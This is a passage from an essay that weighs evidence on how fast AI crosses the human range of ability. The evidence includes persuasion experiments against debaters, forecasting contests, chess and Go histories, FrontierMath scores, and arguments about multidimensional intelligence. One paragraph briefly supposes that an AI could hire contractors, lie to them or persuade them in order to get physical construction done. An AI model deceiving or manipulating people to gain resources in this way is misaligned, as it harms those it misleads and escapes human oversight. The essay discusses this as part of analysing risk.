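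The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
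| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters uses the AI's results from that experiment alone, while the other rows pool several experiments. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

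In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This is strong evidence that skilled people are not near the ceiling in written persuasion, but it doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People lose nothing by changing an opinion on a survey, and the two had already pointed out that people often give to charity of their own accord. They also discussed an earlier test with a £20 bonus, so a £1 bonus would hardly convince them. To test their prediction fairly, researchers would have to ask people to do something they would regret.

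The strongest evidence against their reasoning comes from an experiment that limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from fitting more into the conversation, even though a chat about policy doesn't seem to need superhuman speed. Arguing about as well as a very good debater is impressive, but it is not a new kind of intelligence.

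The number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

The effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling them from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points. If this pattern continued, another tripling would add about four more. But the AI was already sending around 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Reading three times as many in the same time would require a speed of about 380 words a minute, and most adults read at around 240. Reading time would therefore limit the number of claims well before the AI ran out of things to say. Better choice of arguments might still raise the effect, but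 the study gives no estimate of how much.

Most of the effect also faded. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the human effect was too small to detect. There was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The results also come from strangers typing to each other, with copying and pasting switched off. A campaign team with prepared paragraphs might do better than a debater composing every sentence, and so might a friend the participant already trusts.

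### Forecasting and the first AI win

Forecasting is a better test of irreducible error because we can write the error down. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the evidence available supports a probability $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

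$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

A better forecaster can reduce the first term to zero but can't lower the second without more information. For an event with a 70% chance, the second term is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 60% will average 0.22, only slightly worse than the best possible forecast. A campaign manager with a private poll may know that the real chance is 90%, which lowers the second term to 0.09.

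Guessing 50% on every yes-or-no question always gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Astral Codex Ten finds that professional forecasters beat this by 0.13 on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, mostly about geopolitics, which leaves them with a score of about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of this remaining error a better mind could remove.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants forecast questions such as the price of Brent crude and whether a state would restrict data centres, and those who were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also took second and fifth place, with humans third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system.

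One win in a contest like this isn't decisive, because luck plays a large part in the ranking. In the previous Cup, humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world, and a four-month contest can't test forecasts about the next decade.

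The Cup also doesn't test the prediction about teams. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews earlier comparisons and reports that Metaculus's team of professionals had beaten the team of bots every time up to then. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claims that AIs tied with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on another set of questions. But as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the AIs have improved since. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is fair.

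*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their predictions are already failing. It is probably right about the direction of progress in forecasting. AI was well behind good forecasters a year earlier and is now at least level with many of them. But these results show nothing like the 700-point gap in chess, where two humans would never finish a tournament immediately behind the top program's nearest rival.

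Market prices may also be close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, who see the market's probability before giving their own. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none, human or AI, clearly beat the price. This could be because prices are close to that limit, or because there were too few questions to reveal a small advantage. Some traders seem to find mistakes in the prices. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in the site's history, and with so many traders, some will get remarkable results by luck.

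Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates how much better than humans AI could get at forecasting. On a scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100, it puts professionals at 35 and the world's best team at 40 to 50. It then uses the size of earlier advances, including the gap between humans and programs at chess, to guess that AI might level off at 56, 65 or 85. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, AIs at those three levels would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. The author considers these numbers guesswork, but they show how an AI could forecast much better than any human and still be surprised by most news.

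Even a modest forecasting advantage is worth a lot to someone who makes thousands of bets, but less to someone choosing a single policy, who wants to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at this kind of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

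### Experiments, materials, time and consent

Knowing what to do also doesn't guarantee being able to do it. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb, and Lee doubts that any amount of thought could have replaced those trials. He raised this with Bostrom, who had imagined a superintelligence designing microscopic machines and building them in secret. Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer would need fewer tests because it could choose a design that works even if some of its measurements are slightly wrong, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring the gap.

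Computation can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaFold can predict in minutes the shape of a protein that a laboratory might take months to determine. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out. In a field where nobody has done the experiments, a superintelligence would have to run some first.

A drug might take ten years to develop, with three years of thinking and seven of waiting for trial results. An infinitely fast thinker with the same plan would still need seven years. If it also thought well enough to need only half the trials, it might finish in three and a half. But if regulators want to know how many patients survive for five years, the last trial alone takes five years. AI research has a similar constraint, because testing a new training method uses scarce compute.

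Physical construction also causes delays. Even with a complete design for a better chip, someone has to build the factory to make it, which takes years and requires some of the most expensive machines in the world. An AI could find ways to build the factory faster, but pouring the concrete and delivering the machines would still take time.

Until robots can do most of this work, an AI would need people to do it, and Lee expects them to want to know what they are helping with and why. He may be too confident. Construction workers don't usually ask what a warehouse is for. An AI with money could hire a contractor like any other customer, and it could also lie. Permission is harder to get where someone has a reason to check, as when a bank verifies who is opening an account or a city decides whether a power station can go next to a school.

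Better persuasion would help an AI with some of these people, but only if they keep talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to have a conversation, but a farmer who doesn't want to sell his land can stop replying after the first message.

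## How wide the human range is

Even on tasks where performance well above the best human's is possible, AI has to get through the human range first. If that takes 50 years, people will spend decades working with roughly human-level machines before they meet anything far better, but if it takes a few weeks, they will have almost no time to prepare.

### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that AI would cross the human range quickly comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he wrote that in everyday life intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the drawing in 2006 and objected that Einstein should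 be far to the right.

The complete argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains are almost identical in design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps only minor genetic differences separate them.
2. The gap between a dull person and Einstein is therefore tiny beside the gap between a mouse and a person.
3. AI progress has no reason to slow down when it reaches the human range.
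4. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

Yudkowsky's essay stops at the second step. Scott Alexander described the rest in 2017 in a Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He wrote that if AI matched a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all we know it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

### Narrow in design, in performance or in time

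The human range is narrow in design if it would take few changes to turn the village idiot's brain into Einstein's. It is narrow in performance if the two get similar results. It is narrow in time if AI crosses it quickly, and only this kind of narrowness would leave people unprepared.

The similarity of human brains supports narrowness in design but doesn't establish narrowness in performance, because a small change to a machine can have a large effect. A flat battery, for example, can stop a car from starting. AI Impacts concludes that the human range in performance looks large compared with the space below it, even though human brains are so alike. Narrowness in time also requires the third step and an unstated assumption that engineers can improve an AI about as easily as nature turns one human brain into another.

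In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out that ranking minds by the effort of designing them gives a different scale from ranking them by what they can accomplish. In design effort, the gap between chimpanzees and people is clearly larger than the gap among people, since evolution took far longer to produce it. This is less clear for accomplishments, since the village idiot has contributed no more to physics than a chimpanzee has.

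Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his readers thought. He asked them to imagine a virus that kills enough highly intelligent people to lower the whole distribution by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists. Some would be people who manage a McDonald's in our world, but their teachers would have treated them as bright from childhood and trained them accordingly.

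He is probably right that training and encouragement widen the gap we see. But the virus would do more damage among the most intelligent people than his example suggests. If intelligence follows a normal curve, the share of people above the old three-standard-deviation mark would fall from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 32,000. Physics would continue, but general relativity might take much longer to discover.

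Another commenter pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If shared brain parts meant a small gap, the gap between a mouse and Einstein would be tiny too, so we can't use shared parts to judge which gaps are small. A reader made a more useful comparison by listing what Einstein and the village idiot have in common. Both learned a language without lessons, and both can work out what other people believe and want. They differ mostly in deliberate reasoning, which is also the ability AI needs for research.

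### Grace's rocket cars

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks the argument fails even if human brains are as alike as Yudkowsky says. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines someone with a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some travel at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car from scratch and expects that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

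This is a mistake, because a slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. Repairing it might take an afternoon, while getting from the first two-mile-an-hour car to a rocket car took about two centuries. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has a very well-designed brain that isn't working properly, while an AI that performs equally badly may have no such design.

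Grace also argues from genetics. Every generation acquires new mutations, some of which harm the brain. Natural selection removes these only gradually, so at any time people carry different numbers of them and differ in intelligence. This spread would exist whether improving the brain's design was easy or nearly impossible, so it isn't evidence of how hard improvement is. The objection concerns only how quickly AI would cross the human range, and Grace agrees that AI far beyond human ability is likely.

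One reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design, as a broken rocket car does when it is repaired. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is the best that people know how to build, and that it would be strange to have a good design and only broken copies of it. Neural networks have made this less strange than it seemed in 2015, because developers have repeatedly got much better models by enlarging one basic design and training it on more text. An early language model was therefore a little like a rocket car with too small an engine. But unlike a quick repair, enlarging the models took years and a great deal of money.

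### How long computers took

AI Impacts has collected dates for several tasks. In most rows of this table, the crossing starts when a program first matched a weak or untrained human and ends when a program matched the best human.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 20 |
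| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996 (just below specialists) | 2016 | about 20 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) traces progress from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television to Chinook, which drew six games against Marion Tinsley in 1994 before he withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts warns that these data are somewhat unreliable. Chinook was already close to Tinsley's level in 1990, when he won one game of a 14-game match and drew the other 13, according to *CHINOOK* (1996), an article by the program's developers.

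Progress in Go was much less even, with programs spending decades at the bottom of the human range and then crossing the top in months. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because programs rarely entered human tournaments. According to Alexander, the best program of 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it a head start of 11 stones. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

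AI may not have crossed the whole human range in StarCraft. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) treats the crossing as ending with AlphaStar's win over a player who came 13th in that year's championship circuit. AlphaStar's standing relative to people also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

The figure for eye disease covers only a small part of the human range, because the earliest program was already good. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the duration as about ten years, but the dates on the same page are 20 years apart. The 1996 program caught 88% of cases and specialists caught an average of 82%, but the program raised false alarms for about 17% of healthy patients and specialists for only 5%. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% of cases, with about 7% false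 alarms.

Image recognition is the one case in which AI crossed the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained standard on five people who tried the test informally and had a median error rate of 19%. Its expert standard is the 5.1% error rate of a single trained annotator. Programs cut their error rate from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. Three years is a rough figure because both standards rest on so few people, and it applies only to this test. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (January 2024) reported that people were still better than the models at recognising objects in real-world use.

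The table also leaves out the tasks on which machines overtook people almost at once. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, says machines took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon, but mentions arithmetic as a fast exception. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the difference arises because brains are good at the complex patterns that chess partly depends on and bad at the exact calculation that multiplication requires. For some other tasks, we don't know when machines entered the human range because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, researchers test programs only against experts.

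### Chess in points a year

Chess has the best records, so we can work out how fast programs moved through the range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a 1957 program at about 800 Elo points, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human has had. The average rate was

$$\frac{2902 - 800}{2006 - 1957} = \frac{2102}{49} \approx 43 \text{ points a year}.$$

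At this pace, each year's best program would score about 56% against the best of the year before.

The 1957 rating comes from a diagram that gives no source. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* provides a firmer starting point from a Swedish rating list, on which the top program of 1984 had 1,631 points. Programs gained about 58 points a year from then until Rybka, which implies only about 31 a year before 1984. By 2020 the best program had reached 3,558, so programs gained about 47 points a year after passing the best human.

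These rates count against the argument's conclusion but support its third step. Chess programs took decades to cross the human range, but they did not slow down much when they reached the top of it and passed the world champion.

How long a program takes to cross the human range also depends on where we start counting. At 58 points a year, reaching the human record of 2,882 would take about 36 years from a beginner's 800 points, 24 years from the average player's 1,500, and 12 years from the professional level of 2,200. The gap between a competent professional and the best in the world would therefore take much less time to cross than the table suggests.

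### Why the crossing was slow

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but Grace's data seemed to contradict it. He considered several ways to reconcile the two, starting with Grace's theory about harmful mutations. He thought it explained why people differ, but not why the difference between an average person and Einstein should be large compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person.

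Perhaps, then, people use their brains in a very roundabout way when they play chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. Despite the computer's power, her calculator performs only a couple of operations a second. Our brains evolved for moving through the world. A weak chess player may be using their brain the way the girl uses her computer, while a master has found a way to use much more of its power.

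That would make the human range in chess wide for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. But the theory also predicts a narrow range in driving, which consists of recognising objects and moving among them, as brains evolved to do. Alexander saw this as a problem, because self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

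He also considered that a program might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so fall within the human range overall. He accepted this but found it strange that the average landed there so often. One of his readers gave a good explanation: we only hold contests between people and computers where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

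Alexander's last theory is that Hofstadter was right that the human range is immense. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on a scale of animal intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same rate of four points a year, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. It would spend more than 37 of those years between the village idiot and Einstein.

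These scores are invented, but brain sizes make them slightly more plausible. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The largest human brain was 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, and the smallest was 550 bigger than the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander knew that size is a weak guide to intelligence, but he thought it might understate the human range, since most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

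This theory fits a slow crossing of the human range, but it isn't reassuring about what comes afterwards. If evolution produced such a large gain over chimpanzees in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* agrees that most human variation comes from damage that pulls people below a very high peak, but expects that scaling general AI much beyond that peak will be expensive.

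A reader of *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* suggested another explanation, which Alexander doesn't discuss. Performance at chess depends on training as well as on general intelligence. Training a general language model further on British history may improve its answers to history questions by as much as 20 years of AI progress would, while hardly changing its general intelligence. To measure how widely general intelligence varies among people, we would have to compare people with the same training.

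Training probably explains more of the range in chess than any of Alexander's theories. Magnus Carlsen was once a beginner, so a single brain has covered nearly the whole range. Harmful mutations can account for much of the rest, because they can make brains of the same design perform very differently. If so, the histories in the table are good evidence about how long AI takes to master a particular skill, but weaker evidence about general intelligence.

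### Language models since 2022

Language models come much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because a single model can attempt almost any task that people do with words. Grace had already given a reason to expect general AI to advance faster than chess programs, which gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. She estimated very roughly that a human brain of twice the size would play about 300 points better. She counted a doubling as about seven standard deviations of brain size. Since brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, that corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence, which she took to be worth 300 points.

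The 2,100 points from beginner to best human would take seven doublings at 300 points a doubling, and between 35 and 70 at the chess programs' rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the figure Genewein and colleagues use, it doubles about 3.3 times a year. Crossing the human range would then take about two years for a system that improves with size as brains seem to, and between 10 and 21 years for one that improves as chess programs did. Grace called each of her correlations problematic, and nobody knows whether language models resemble brains in this respect. But the estimate shows that the crossing could be very short elsewhere even though it took 49 years in chess.

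AI's progress through the human range has so far taken years. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it wrote fluent essays but made mistakes in school arithmetic. By the summer of 2025, systems from two companies had solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

Several critics think this record refutes Yudkowsky. In one version of their argument, GPT-2, released in 2019, was roughly as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and GPT-4, released four years later in March 2023, was at least as intelligent as the village idiot. If the gap between the village idiot and Einstein were a twentieth as large, AI progressing at a steady pace would have crossed it in about ten weeks, producing an artificial Einstein by June 2023.

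Others reply that the drawing showed how much room there is above Einstein, not how long AI would take to reach him, so the progress of language models is irrelevant to it. But Yudkowsky himself agreed in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance, and he later confirmed that he meant the time AI would need to go from apparently matching a village idiot to apparently matching Einstein. He had not changed his mind about the room above Einstein. He also argued that models had perhaps only reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, and that the period in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

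Five years is a tenth of the time that chess took, but it is longer than some people expected. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected that AI would at some point take only weeks or hours to become far more intelligent than anything else around. Several people who followed his work then remember expecting AI to cross the whole human range in days or months. That has not been true of the models we have had so far. Yudkowsky's prediction in the debate is harder to judge, because the sudden jump it described might still happen.

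People also disagree about whether language models have entered the human range at all. Humans still learn far more from each example than models do, and some critics of the scale think that models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. One test is whether a model working alone does a job as well as the worst people who make a living at it. In 2025, participants in the dispute thought models might pass this test for tutoring and therapy, and fail it for many jobs that take weeks of independent work. If the village idiot's level means holding down an ordinary job without help, AI may have entered the human range only very recently, if at all, and we can't yet say how long it will take to cross it.

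The critics have refuted the claim that the human range is extremely narrow in time, at least for the way people build AI now. They haven't refuted the claim about design, because language models aren't evidence of how much human brains differ. The models have also kept improving, as we would expect from the third step of the argument.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Research mathematics is the clearest example of AI crossing the human range quickly. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions whose answers a computer can check. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese news site QbitAI, the best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It later solved the last problem that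 no AI had solved, and Epoch declared that the tier could no longer separate the best models.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correct answers get no credit when the answer key is wrong, so the early score may be too low, but this can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get credit for, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the rest.

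A percentage score also makes steady progress look sudden. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch's capabilities index uses, with its steepness set to 1, a model that scores 5% is 2.9 units below the difficulty of the test, and one that scores 97.6% is 3.7 units above it. If ability rose by these 6.6 units at a steady pace over the 14 months, the score would have climbed from 20% to 80% in less than six months. At the same pace, models would have taken about eight months before July 2025 to make the barely noticeable rise from 0.1% to 5%.

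The human range on Tier 4 is also unusual. A typical adult would score zero, and so would most people with a mathematics degree. A specialist might solve a problem in their own field given enough time, but probably no single mathematician could solve most of a set that covers so many fields. A model that scored 5% was therefore already above nearly everyone, so the 14 months cover only the top of the human range and some of the space beyond it. If we count from when ChatGPT struggled with school arithmetic instead, AI took just under four years to cross the human range in mathematics.

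That is still much faster than chess, and it happened in a subject many people regard as the height of human thought. Other work may not go as quickly, because a program can check millions of numerical answers but not whether a manager hired the right person.

### Does money shorten the crossing?

A developer earns very little from a program that does a job worse than the worst employee. Once the program can do the job tolerably well, customers will pay for it, and the developer can spend the income on more chips and researchers. Each further improvement opens up better-paid work. Investment might therefore rise just as AI enters the human range, and AI might then cross that range faster than we would expect from its earlier progress.

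Go partly fits this pattern. Programs had improved slowly for decades before DeepMind took up the game with a large team and Google's computers. Readers of Alexander's essay noted that AlphaGo once used about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, but that the version that beat the world's top player in 2017 ran on a single machine. DeepMind also had better methods, so money doesn't fully explain the improvement.

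We can estimate the size of the effect from the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for chips, software and spending. Spending grows 2.5-fold a year, and the three rates together double effective compute about 3.5 times a year, before the paper rounds the total down. Suppose the human range is 14 doublings wide and only the growth in spending changes.

| Yearly growth in spending | Doublings of effective compute a year | Years to cross |
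| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| 2.5-fold | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 5-fold | 4.5 | 3.1 |

Doubling the growth rate of spending saves less than a year, because cheaper chips and better software already account for much of the progress. The table doesn't include the effect of hiring more researchers with the extra money, which might speed up software improvements. Spending can't grow at either rate for long. At 2.5-fold a year it would be 39 times as high after four years, and at fivefold it would be nearly 150 times as high by the end of the crossing. Investors also try to anticipate profits, and if they invest before AI reaches the human range, less of the increase in spending is left for the crossing.

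When spending levels off, AI could be anywhere in the human range or beyond it. Investors have no special reason to stop at the level of the best human. A drug company that would pay for an AI chemist as good as its best employee would presumably pay more for a better one, if the improvement was worth the cost.

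## Why AI is unlikely to match humans on every ability at once

Chess ratings and mathematics scores each measure a single ability, so we can't use either to determine when AI as a whole would reach human level. Some writers think that question has no answer, because intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of than humans do.

### Is there a ladder of intelligence?

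Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence is made up of many abilities and can't be ranked on a single scale. People tend to picture it as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, a genius near the top and AI climbing past. Kelly challenges his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. Nobody can, because zoologists can measure many particular abilities but have no measure of overall intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, and a calculator does arithmetic better than any person. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects AIs to exceed us in many dimensions, but thinks that "no one entity will do all we do better".

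Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version. These two philosophers treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. A researcher could choose some weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally reasonable set of weights would give a very different number. (The Legg–Hutter score is one such choice, which favours simple tasks.)

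Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't see in people. A high score on an IQ test therefore doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so does a person who falls for an optical illusion, so one silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence.

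They are right that any single score is partly arbitrary, but Kelly goes too far in calling the comparison "meaningless". If one athlete runs, swims and jumps better than another, she is the better athlete however we weight the three events. Superintelligence, meaning far exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a comparison of this kind. Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. His own view makes this unlikely, because we would have to be at the maximum in every one of intelligence's many dimensions, and he accepts that calculators have already passed us in one.

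His argument about trade-offs is better. An engineer can't optimise one design for everything, so a general-purpose mind should do worse than specialists at their own tasks. Even after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* similarly argues that a system that uses a fixed amount of energy on a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same amount over many.

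This is a good reason to expect specialised AI to beat general AI that has the same resources. But to surpass people, a general AI only has to beat human brains, which also spread their energy over many tasks. Software is also easier to combine than machinery. For example, a language model can run a chess program without getting worse at French. Yampolskiy points out that an AI agent can contain many algorithms and choose among them.

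General models sometimes beat specialized ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model that Anthropic released in November 2026, outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots when tested on controlling a simulated two-armed robot.

### Ten abilities, one a year

Another reason to expect AI to pass human level without stopping is that, if intelligence consists of many abilities, a developer who wanted to match people exactly would have to take abilities away from the machine. This reason doesn't depend on how alike human brains are. Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913, because most people can't either.

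Humans also have a peculiar pattern of strengths. Yampolskiy cites a finding that people are much worse at planning the longest route through a set of points than the shortest. When looking for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. He also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres at random. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Engineers have no reason to build every machine this way.

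Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable. Even if that is true, in practice people learn some things much more easily than others, and that difference is enough for the argument to hold.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computer progress to a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In this picture, by the time computers matched humans on the last of these abilities, they would already be far better than humans at the ones in the lowlands.

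We can put numbers on this. Suppose that a system has ten abilities and that one of them passes the level of the best human each year. Suppose also that every ability doubles each year on some fixed measure, such as the number of problems solved in an hour. After $t$ years, the ability that passes in year $k$ is at

$$A_k(t) = 2^{\,t-k}$$

times the human level. When the tenth ability passes, the first is at $2^9$, or 512 times human level. The fifth is at 32 times and the sixth at 16. The day before, a critic could still truthfully say that the best people were better than AI at something.

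The same numbers show why Chilson and Schwitzgebel distrust a single score. The date on which this system reaches "human level" depends on how we combine its ten abilities:

| Standard for human level | Years to reach it | Strongest ability | Weakest ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average of the ten equals the human level | 3.3 | 5 times human | about 1/100 of human |
| Five abilities are above human level and five equally far below | 5.5 | 23 times human | 1/23 of human |
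| All ten have reached human level | 10 | 512 times human | equal to human |

The system doesn't resemble a person at any of these points. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect AI to acquire a broad range of abilities without passing through a humanlike phase. They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people might fail to notice superintelligence approaching if they wait for such a phase first.

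The figure of 512 comes from a nine-year gap and a doubling time of one year. If the abilities passed human level a month apart, the first would have only a nine-month lead and would be at 1.7 times human level when the last one reached it. Developers might also move effort from the strong abilities to the weak ones, which would narrow the lead.

Abilities can also level off. If none could exceed four times human level, eight of the ten would be at that limit when the tenth passed human level. AI would have no lead in an ability with no room above the best human, such as playing noughts and crosses. Even a real lead may be worth little, as someone who needs one letter translated by tomorrow gains nothing from a translator that works 512 times as fast as a human.

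Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the capabilities index depends on this. But AI abilities improving together would undermine the argument only if they also passed human level at about the same time. Moravec's flood has a single water level, and it still covers the lowlands decades before the peaks.

A more serious problem is that the example treats human level as a line, when people's abilities vary widely. AI took 49 years to cross the human range in chess. If it took that long on each of the ten abilities in the example, all ten would be inside the range together for 40 years. If each crossing took less than nine years, the ten would never all be inside it at once. The argument therefore works only if the abilities enter the human range over a period that is long compared with the time each takes to cross it. That is clearly true of machines as a whole,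 which passed us at arithmetic in the 1940s and still can't match us at many kinds of housework. It is less clear for the abilities that language models have gained since 2022.

### From Fermat's Last Theorem to expense claims

The best AI systems of late 2026 are much better at some tasks than at others. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. By September 2026, the best model was close to perfect on FrontierMath's research-level problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

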